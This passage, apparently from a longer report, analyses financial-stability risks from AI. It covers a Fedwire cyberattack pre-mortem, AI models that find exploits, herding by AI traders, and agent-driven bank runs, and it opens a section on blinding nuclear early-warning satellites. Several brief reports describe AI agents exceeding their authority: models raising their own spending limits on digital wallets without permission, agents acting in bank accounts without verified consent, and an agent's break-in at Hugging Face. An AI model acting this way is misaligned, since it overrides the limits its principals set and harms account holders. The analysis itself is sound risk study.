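Eisenbach and colleagues call their study a pre-mortem because it examines a crippling attack before one happens. They recalculated each day of Fedwire payments in 2018 as if one of the five most active banks could not send payments. Fedwire can still credit money to a bank whose computers are down, so the attacked bank would become a "liquidity black hole" that takes in money and pays nothing out.

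They then worked out what reserves every other bank would have had at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. For example, if a bank usually ends the day with $10 billion and the standard deviation is $1 billion, its threshold is $8 billion. If the attacked bank fails to send it $3 billion, it ends the day with $7 billion and counts as impaired.

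In the 2021 revision of the study, on average only 6% of the other banks were impaired, but they included many of the largest and held 38% of bank assets. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), reports that an attack would impair 31% of the network on average. In either version, losing one bank for one day would leave banks with about a third of the system's assets unusually short of cash.

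The failure of a shared supplier could do more damage. When Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that a company serving several large and medium-sized banks had failed, banks holding an average of 60% of assets were impaired. That figure appears to include the supplier's own customers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38%.

Attackers could also reach the large banks through small ones. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, an attack on the right group of American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would have impaired at least one of the top five banks. Such a group contained 24 banks on average, and the attackers would have had to know which ones to choose. If the small banks shared a supplier, attackers could much more easily hit that many at once.

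An attack on the worst possible day would have affected about 63% more of the network than one on an average day, but attackers would need detailed inside knowledge to pick that day.

In another simulation, banks stopped making payments once their net outflow passed its highest level of the year. This barely changed the number of impaired banks, but the value of missed payments rose to more than 2.5 times America's daily GDP. Most of these payments were transfers between financial firms, and many would only have been late, so their value does not measure lost output.

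The study assumes that the attack succeeds, so it can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is. An impaired bank is also far from bankrupt, and the simulations leave out how the Federal Reserve would respond.

### Where central banks can break the chain

A central bank can lend to the banks that are waiting for money, though it cannot repair another bank's computers. It creates reserves itself, so it cannot run out of them. In the pre-mortem, the total shortfall averaged $122 billion on day one and $1 trillion by day five, which was about 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.

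Federal Reserve lending has contained payment disruptions before. On 21 November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York paying for government bonds that it could not pass on to their buyers. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $22 billion overnight, and the bank soon fixed the software. On 11 September 2001 the attacks on the World Trade Center cut communications at several banks in lower Manhattan, and other banks began to hold back payments. The Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion the day after the attacks, and no general run followed.

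Governments and central banks can also keep payment systems open late, relax liquidity rules for a few days, or close all banks temporarily while engineers fix the systems. They can confirm publicly which banks are unaffected. Deposit insurance gives ordinary customers less reason to rush to withdraw their money, though it does little for companies with balances far above the insured limit.

Corrupted records are much harder to recover from than an outage. After an outage, a bank can restart its computers and send the payments that are waiting. If attackers have changed the balances, a bank that restarts could pay the wrong people, and Fedwire payments are final. Before restarting, the bank would have to rebuild its accounts by checking them against the records of customers and other banks.

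Backups may not help much if attackers have been altering records for a long time. Eisenbach and colleagues cite figures from 2020 suggesting that financial firms took more than six months, on average, to notice a breach. If someone had been altering records for 60 days, every backup from that period could contain false entries. The bank would have to restore an older copy and re-enter two months of transactions. Many American banks store protected copies of customer accounts every night under a scheme called Sheltered Harbor, but those copies could also contain false balances if nobody had noticed the changes.

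In the meantime, the bank could not tell depositors how much money they had or show the central bank that it had assets to pledge for a loan. Some missing payments might never arrive. If all of them became permanent losses, the pre-mortem suggests that one of the worst-affected banks could lose 37% of its core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Emergency loans would give such a bank time but would not replace the lost capital.

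### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them with little human help. It did not release the model to the public. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Anthropic shared it with about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their systems first. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Adrian and colleagues, one of these flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

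Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called a meeting of Wall Street bank leaders and Jay Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve. Discussion of the model then dominated the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Washington. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Several European officials and bankers had not been able to test it and could not judge how serious the threat was.

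Mythos Preview was soon no longer unique. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. The ESRB report says that models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average. By May 2026 both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had taken over the whole network in some attempts. That month the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the country's financial regulator said that AI models were already more capable in this area than a skilled practitioner, Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

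Attacks also became cheap. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates that the computing for a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000. With other leading models it would cost about a fifth as much, and with the cheapest as little as $50 to $100.

These are prices per attempt, and a cheaper model may fail more often. But if a model that cost $75 per attempt succeeded only once in 100 tries, each success would still cost $7,500. Being noticed during the 99 failures would be a bigger worry for an attacker than the cost.

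Official warnings became stronger through the year. The IMF note, published in June, argues that banks can no longer rely on keeping intruders out, and recommends dividing networks into sections so that someone who breaks into one cannot reach the rest. CMS's *ESRB*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the European Systemic Risk Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The European Central Bank (ECB) gave banks until 31 October to explain how they would deal with AI-enabled attacks, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026).

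In August Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system. He called AI's effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for finance, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The FSB (2026) adds that AI-aided cyberattacks could undermine confidence across whole markets.

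By late autumn, European banks showed little sign of having caught up. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

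These warnings are not fully independent, because they draw on much of the same evidence, mainly tests of a few models and a handful of incidents. Bailey's letter, for instance, cited the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, according to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ESRB report acknowledges that there is little data on how attackers use these models in practice. The tests are good evidence that attackers can do more than before, but much weaker evidence about whether banks would stop working.

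### Failures that did not become crises

Shared dependencies have already failed on a large scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. The ESRB report describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and cites an estimate that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

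CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, although its customers had to repair many computers by hand. The company quickly explained what had happened, so people had little reason to suspect that their money was missing. The big stock exchanges and the main American payment systems stayed open. An attacker would instead have tried to hide the cause, break computers again after each repair, and choose a day when banks were short of cash.

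In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to a Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The case is therefore good evidence that a company's own AI tools can give attackers a way in, though only weak evidence that AI makes attackers stronger.

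Banks do not settle payments with one another through Binance, so the theft did not interrupt those payments. The loss was huge for a robbery but small compared with the banking system's resources. JPMorgan's 2024 profit alone was about nine times as large.

Thieves also have a reason to keep payments working, because they need to move what they steal. Hostile states and a few ideological groups have the best reason to stop payments altogether. A state would have to consider retaliation and, in many cases, damage to its own trade. But attackers may shut down more than they meant to, as those behind NotPetya did.

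The outages of November 2026 show how AI could disrupt banks without an attack. Between 11 and 17 November, systems failed at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

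There was an indirect connection, though, because organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. The ESRB report had warned in July that banks may have to choose between installing a fix quickly, which could cause an outage, and testing it properly, which leaves the flaw open for longer.

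Suppose a bank installs 400 urgent fixes a year. If careful testing keeps each fix's chance of causing an outage to 0.1%, the bank should expect one such outage about every two and a half years. If hurrying raises the chance to 0.5%, it should expect two a year. Frequent outages could slowly damage confidence even if each is minor.

Even central banks' own payment systems have failed without causing a crisis. Adrian and colleagues mention a fault at the Bank of England in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's system in February 2025, both of which disrupted important markets. Payments were late, but banks expected them to arrive. No large bank in these cases went several days without being able to make payments, and nobody had to wonder whether a bank's records were genuine. These cases suggest that banks can cope with short failures that have a known cause, but they are little evidence of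 what would happen in a long attack by someone who wants to cause panic.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Thieves can use the same AI models to find flaws in software as the company that wrote it. Optimists point out that the company has advantages, since it has the source code, can check a program before anyone uses it, and may get the best models first. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed six times as many security flaws each month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, fixing most of them would leave attackers with fewer to exploit.

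AI can also help defenders after a break-in. Adrian and colleagues describe systems that detect unusual behaviour, isolate infected machines and prioritise what to restore. Attackers who have to move through a network step by step may therefore face a defence that reacts as fast as they do.

The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a bank has to protect everything. A software fix also doesn't protect a bank until the bank installs it. Many banks still use old systems that are hard to update, and they cannot simply switch off a payment system in the middle of the day to install a fix.

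Suppose attackers used to need 21 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, while a bank needed 14 days to test and install the fix. The bank was safe with a week to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days. If the bank also uses AI and halves its own time to seven days, it is still exposed for six days, which is worse than before either side used AI.

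The number of fixes needed is also growing. Software makers and researchers reported about ten critical flaws a day between 2022 and 2025, and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that these counts also reflect the growth of the software industry. Reporting more flaws may be good in the long run because it allows them to be fixed, but each report gives banks more urgent work.

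Defenders also don't always get the best models first. European institutions waited longer than American ones for access to Mythos Preview. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Any bank that relied on them for defence lost them with little warning. Smaller banks and poorer countries may have neither the models nor enough staff to act on what the models find.

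The ESRB report forecasts that attackers will have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and that defenders will benefit more in the long term. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but the long-term benefit will depend on how well people maintain their software. A browser with a large team and automatic updates may already be getting safer, but a bank that runs 30-year-old programs, or depends on a small supplier that rarely updates its code, could remain exposed for years.

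### What would raise or lower concern

There would be more reason for concern if attackers used a single flaw to get into many banks within a few days, even if they only stole data. This would show the first step of the chain works in practice, and that attackers with a different aim could have stopped payments. Discovering that someone had been secretly altering a large bank's records for weeks would be more worrying still, because emergency lending is much less effective against that kind of damage.

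If banks unaffected by an ordinary outage began delaying payments, or their depositors moved large sums out, confidence would be more fragile than it was in 2024. A series of failed updates at the companies that run payment systems would also be a bad sign, even if no attacker was involved.

Concern should fall if banks show in realistic, independently supervised exercises that they can rebuild corrupted records and resume payments within a day or two. It should also fall if banks and their suppliers start installing urgent fixes within hours instead of weeks, without causing more outages. If fewer new critical flaws are reported while AI models continue to improve, defenders are probably running out of flaws to fix, but people could also have stopped reporting the flaws they find.

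## Could AI traders and agents cause a financial crisis by accident?

AI systems are unlikely to cause a financial crisis by accident yet because they control too few trades and deposits, but that could change quickly. Much simpler trading programs have already caused sudden crashes and huge losses that their owners never intended.

### Two failures before AI

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2.32 pm in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, according to a joint report that September by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

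High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms rarely hold anything for long, and by 2.41 they were selling too. They also traded contracts rapidly with each other, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

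At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the futures began to recover. Shares took longer, because many firms' automated systems had stopped trading. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. By 3 pm most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

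Researchers still disagree about who was to blame. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which suggests that they spread the crash without starting it. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, of contributing to it with large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing fake orders, but it is unclear how much those orders affected prices that afternoon.

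The second failure began with a faulty software update. Knight Capital, one of the biggest traders of American shares, had put new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9.30 am on 1 August 2012, orders meant for the new code switched on the old function. The server then kept sending orders without tracking whether Knight had already bought or sold enough.

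According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Investors rescued it with $400 million a few days later, and a rival took it over in 2013.

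The flash crash reversed within the hour because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares had fallen. The pause gave buyers time to come back, and prices recovered before many lenders could demand their money. Knight's loss was permanent because it had bought at high prices and sold at low ones, and the firms on the other side of those trades kept their gains. But Knight was rescued before it defaulted, so the damage did not spread to its lenders and trading partners. An accident like these could become a financial crisis only if prices stayed low for longer or the losses reached other institutions.

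### When falling prices force people to sell

Borrowing makes both more likely. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, and its lenders limit its holdings to five times its own money. If share prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth $99 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $19 million. It may now hold only $95 million of shares, so it has to sell $4 million. Those sales push prices down further, forcing other funds to sell too.

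Suppose each 1% fall in prices causes sales that lower prices by a further *k*%. The first fall of 1% leads to another of *k*%, which leads to another of *k*²%, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total fall is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)%

An initial fall of 1% becomes 2% if *k* is 0.5 and 2.5% if *k* is 0.6. Small changes in *k* matter most when it is already high, so an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total fall from 5% to 10%. If *k* is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it, such as new buyers or a central bank.

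*k* changes from hour to hour, and nobody can measure it reliably in advance. But real markets do behave this way. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds fell. Many pension funds had borrowed against these bonds, and they sold bonds to meet their lenders' demands for cash, which lowered the price further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks.

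### Why similar models could matter

The value of *k* depends on how many firms sell at the same time and how many are willing to buy. Imagine ten firms that each sell $1 billion of shares for every 1% fall in prices, in a market where every $1 billion of net sales lowers prices by 0.09%. Then *k* is 0.9, and an initial 1% fall grows to 10%. If five of the firms used a different model and did nothing, *k* would be 0.45 and the total fall would be only 1.8%. If those five bought the same amount instead, their purchases would cancel out the sales and the fall would stop at 1%.

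Firms can become similar without copying one another. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used mathematical models to choose shares lost heavily over three days, although the wider market was fairly calm. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one large fund sold in a hurry to raise cash, which lowered the prices of shares that the others also held and forced them to sell as well. The funds had developed their models separately but ended up with much the same shares.

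AI could make such overlap more common. In a 2024 Bank of England survey, three suppliers provided 44% of the AI models that British financial firms obtained from outside, up from 18% in 2022 (Rodríguez Fernández, *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). A single flaw, or false information planted by a manipulator, could then affect many firms at once.

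The 44% figure is better evidence that firms depend on a few suppliers than that they trade alike. Firms use AI for many jobs besides trading, and two firms can give the same model different data and goals. But each firm has good reason to choose the best-performing model, and none pays for the extra losses its choice may cause others in a crash. The market could therefore become more fragile without any firm being obviously careless.

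### Agents that move deposits

Until now, customers in a bank run have had to hear bad news, decide what to do and transfer their money themselves. An AI agent could watch interest rates and news about banks all day and move a customer's savings without asking. Barr discussed this in a speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes him as warning of "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks and regulators to respond in the usual ways.

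People with phones can already pull their money out of a bank quickly. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew about a quarter of its deposits in one day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, and regulators closed the bank. If AI agents had been acting for those customers, the first day's withdrawals might have taken only minutes.

The invented bank from the previous section owed its depositors $100 billion and held $15 billion in reserves. If agents managed a fifth of the deposits and all withdrew them because of the same false rumour, $20 billion would leave before anyone at the bank had checked the story. The bank would have to borrow or sell loans at once. An agent might have reason to withdraw even if the rumour looked false, in case the others did.

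Such a run does not seem imminent. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to the many depositors who never move their money. Agents could also make some runs less likely. An agent could spread a customer's savings over several banks so that no account exceeded the insured limit ($250,000 in the United States), leaving the customer with little to fear if one bank failed. The greater danger is from agents that manage large company balances, which can exceed that limit. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured.

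A bank may also be unable to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent. Barr said major banks have found agents trying to act in retail accounts and could not verify that the customers had consented. He did not name the banks, and the reports do not show how often this happened or whether any money moved. In a run, a bank that blocked every unverified agent might protect its reserves but frighten customers whose genuine instructions it refused.

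### Would AI make a crisis faster?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that it would. They say a bank or fund tries to make a profit on most days, but in a crisis it tries to survive and has to choose between staying in the market and getting out. If a shock is small, staying is better, and buying cheap assets may be better still. If the shock is large enough that others will probably sell, selling before they do is safest.

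People often take days to make this choice because they have to gather information and guess what their competitors are doing. AI systems could make it in minutes, partly because they can learn how other AI systems tend to react. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to calm markets after many small shocks but to make serious crises faster and more severe. A collapse that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

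This argument is theoretical, and speed alone need not make a crisis worse. In the flash crash, prices fell very fast and recovered just as fast. Speed does most harm when people have to organise the remedy, for example by agreeing on an emergency loan or finding a buyer for a failing bank over a weekend. Financial crises are also rare and differ from one another, so AI systems have few examples to learn from. Their behaviour in calm markets may be a poor guide to how they would behave in a crisis.

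### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

The best-known experiment is somewhat reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, working at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic studies of herding using language models instead of people. In these studies, traders take turns buying or selling an asset without knowing its true value. Each gets a private clue, which may be wrong, and can see what earlier traders did. People often ignore their own clue, but the language models relied mainly on theirs and made more rational decisions than the people in the original studies. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by investors copying one another.

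They also found that the models could follow the crowd when told to maximise profit in a situation where doing so was profitable. A bigger limitation for judging crash risk is that the experiment gives each trader a separate clue. At real firms, many copies of one model may read the same news and draw the same conclusion, so they could all sell at the same moment even if each ignored the crowd.

Two other experiments from 2025 suggest that this matters. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put language models in a simulated market known to produce bubbles when people trade in it. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value, with only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's do. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira gave models different roles, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends. The models kept to their roles even when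 this lost money, and similar instructions could lead them to act alike. A market full of AI traders might therefore be steadier than a human one most of the time but still have too few buyers during a sell-off.

The Bank of England, the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements have begun to study which features of an agent's design cause herding. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the project, called Logos, which was still under way in June. The project would be most useful if it included funds that trade with borrowed money, because the three experiments from 2025 did not set out to test forced sales.

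### How much freedom do AI systems have today?

Computers already do much of the trading in big markets. Rodríguez Fernández cites an IMF estimate that algorithms account for about 70% of trading in American shares and 50% in futures. But most of these programs follow fixed rules or make narrow statistical predictions, and people decide what they may trade and how much they may risk. Breeden says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Barr said that generative AI, which includes language models, was not yet widely used to trade on its own.

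AI can affect markets even when a person approves every strategy. Adrian (2026), head of the IMF's capital markets department, notes in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that AI helps firms write and test trading strategies faster. If many firms asked the same model for ideas, they could end up with similar strategies, even without AI systems placing any trades. Adrian also expects automated trading to spread to assets that are harder to sell, where a rush of orders would move prices further.

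The IMF found that investment funds that advertise their use of AI traded more than other funds, and that their trading rose sharply when markets fell in March 2020. This offers a little evidence that they may react more strongly to stress, but the amount of trading does not show whether they were buying or selling as markets fell.

Agents have even less control over deposits. Breeden says consumers have mostly used them for recommendations and then made the payment themselves, although technology companies and payment systems are working to automate that last step. Cryptocurrency companies already let agents make payments. Charles reports that AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through one payment system run by the exchange Coinbase, and that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on another company's digital wallets without permission. The transaction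 count does not measure how much money moved, and neither finding concerns ordinary bank accounts, but the second suggests that banks cannot safely rely on spending limits that an agent can change.

### Halts, withdrawal limits and emergency loans

Trading halts are the most direct remedy for a sudden crash. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close until the next day. The fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger the market-wide halts then in force. Under the current rules, trading stopped four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

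A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached each limit, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the system that night, four trading days after it began.

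Adrian points out that halts may work less well in private and fragmented markets, where no single exchange can stop all trading. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A kill switch could help if the models were all selling. But it would also remove any that were buying, and the strangest prices of May 2010 appeared after automated traders had withdrawn from the market.

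Banks could slow down a run by limiting how much an agent can move in an hour, or by asking the customer to confirm large transfers. Barr wants banks to check an agent's identity and the customer's consent to each kind of action. But a limit that takes effect only under stress can speed up a run. From 2016, some American investment funds that people use much like bank accounts could block withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors left faster when a fund came close to that level, because they feared being trapped. The SEC abolished the rule in 2023. A limit that always applies gives customers no reason to rush, though it makes the account less convenient even in normal times.

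Emergency loans from a central bank may come too late, because the borrowing bank must first hand over assets as security. Silicon Valley Bank could not transfer enough assets to the Federal Reserve in time during its two-day run. If runs took minutes, banks would need to have the security in place beforehand. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest emergency lending that starts automatically. That would solve the problem of speed, but the money could go to a bank that was already insolvent. Many investment funds cannot borrow from a central bank, which is why the Bank of England had to buy bonds in 2022.

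More varied models would reduce the danger, but regulators would find variety hard to enforce. Firms keep their strategies secret, and models from competing developers may have learned from much the same data. Even very different models would not help if their owners all had to sell to satisfy lenders. Regulators could at least find out which models the largest firms use and test how they react to the same bad news. But Rodríguez Fernández notes that the guidance US regulators issued in April 2026 on how banks should check their models leaves out generative AI and agents.

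Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, argues in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty* (2026) that no country benefits from AI that destabilises markets, so even rivals should be able to agree on a basic code of conduct and on ways to manage incidents. In June she went further and called for global rules modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, as The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) reports. That model suits cyberattacks better than accidental crashes, because such treaties restrict who has a technology, and a crash could come from thousands of firms and savers using AI legally.

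### A fall in AI shares is a different danger

When central bankers warn about AI and financial stability, they often mean that the shares of AI companies may be overpriced. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its latest stability report named AI as a risk. Their reasons included cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and the chance that disappointing profits would bring down the stock market, so the figure is a poor measure of how many worry about AI traders.

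A crash in AI shares could happen even if people made every trade. Adrian said in June that American share prices were high by historical standards but that strong profits had supported them. He was more concerned about debt. The biggest technology companies were borrowing about half the cost of their AI data centres and chips, which may be out of date before the companies have repaid the loans. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Lagarde has said that when share prices and private debt rise sharply together, a financial crisis follows within two years about one time in seven. She added that growth in private debt was still contained.

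The two dangers could combine if investors' disappointment with AI started a fall in share prices and similar trading models then made it larger. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned that if expectations about AI changed, investors might pull money out of funds that hold many AI shares, forcing the funds to sell, EconoTimes reports.

### What would raise or lower concern

There would be more reason to worry if regulators found that AI systems at several large firms had sold the same assets within minutes of one another and the firms could not explain why. If such selling caused a crash that lasted for days or left a lender unpaid, it would be much more serious than another flash crash. It would also be a bad sign if AI agents became free to trade with large amounts of borrowed money in markets without trading halts.

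The most important thing to monitor about deposits is how much money agents can move without asking anyone. If this exceeded the cash that many banks can raise in an hour, a false rumour could do serious damage.

The strongest reason to worry less would be a severe market shock in which AI systems traded freely and enough of them bought while others sold. Simulations could provide some reassurance sooner if *k* stayed low, even after very bad news, when agents from different developers traded with borrowed money. Concern about banks should fall if they can reliably tell authorised agents from others and show in unannounced tests that they can borrow from the central bank within minutes.

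## Why could blinding a satellite provoke a nuclear power?

Blinding an early-warning satellite could provoke a nuclear power because the loss of data may look like the start of a nuclear attack, and its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether it is one. AI could help someone cause the loss or affect how officers interpret it. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through autonomous weapons. But the danger is older than modern AI and comes mainly from how nuclear powers detect attacks and how they have threatened to respond.

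### How satellites and radars work together

An early-warning satellite uses an infrared sensor to detect the heat of a missile's engines, often within a minute or so of launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and after that the satellite has little to detect. Ground radars pick up the missile later, when it rises above their horizon, and track it to calculate where it will land. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, notes that the United States still does almost all of this tracking from land and sea.

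American officers look for agreement between infrared sensors and radar before they treat a warning as real. Sunlight can set off a false alarm in an infrared sensor, and the rising Moon once set one off in a radar, but a harmless event is unlikely to do both at once. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes this procedure from a partly censored American military document from 2011, and parts of the procedure may have changed since then.

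A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose a satellite raises the alarm after two minutes, officers need five minutes to assess it, and a launch order takes five minutes to carry out. The president then has 18 minutes to decide. If the satellite is disabled and the first alarm comes from a radar after 15 minutes, the president has five minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, which would leave no time to decide even with a working satellite.

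Leaders can wait until the missiles land and then retaliate with whatever survives, especially missiles on submarines at sea. But the United States and Russia both keep the option of launching under attack, which means firing after they detect incoming missiles but before those missiles hit. This option depends on early warning.

### American, Russian and Chinese systems

The main American missile-warning satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where each stays over the same part of the Earth. Other sensors, on long, looping orbits, cover the far north. Lockheed Martin's *Space-Based Missile Warning, Tracking & Defense* lists two replacements, with better protection against interference, that the company expects to have ready for launch in 2026 and 2027. The United States is also adding larger numbers of satellites in lower orbits, so losing one would matter less. Its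 main warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain.

Russia has fewer satellites, and outsiders are unsure how many of them work. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who runs the website Russian strategic nuclear forces, estimated in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one was still functioning. Within days other specialists pointed out that the newer satellites need less precise orbits than the old ones, so they could still be working without regular orbit corrections. In *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), Podvig accepted that these specialists might be right. The website's *Early warning* page now lists four satellites that may be working. Four would be enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

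Russia may be slow to replace any satellites that fail. It carried out only 17 space launches in 2025, compared with an average of at least 26 a year between 1995 and 2015, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. It therefore depends heavily on its radars, at 11 sites around its borders and in Belarus.

China's early-warning system is the newest. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that China seemed to be considering launch under attack, though probably only during a crisis. Under that policy, it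 would fire its missiles before the incoming ones landed. The faster China plans to respond, the more it would fear losing its satellites.

### Ways to blind a satellite

An attacker can interfere with a satellite's sensor, its radio links, its computers or the spacecraft itself. Some methods leave no lasting damage, and some make it hard to tell who was responsible.

| Method | Effect | Reversible? | Can the victim identify the attacker? |
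|---|---|---|---|
| Dazzling by laser | Floods the sensor with light | Usually, but a powerful laser can ruin the sensor | Sometimes, from the direction of the light |
| Jamming | Drowns radio signals in noise | Yes, once the jamming stops | Often, but tracing the source can take time |
| Computer intrusion | Stops or falsifies data, often at a ground station | Sometimes | With difficulty, and perhaps only after weeks |
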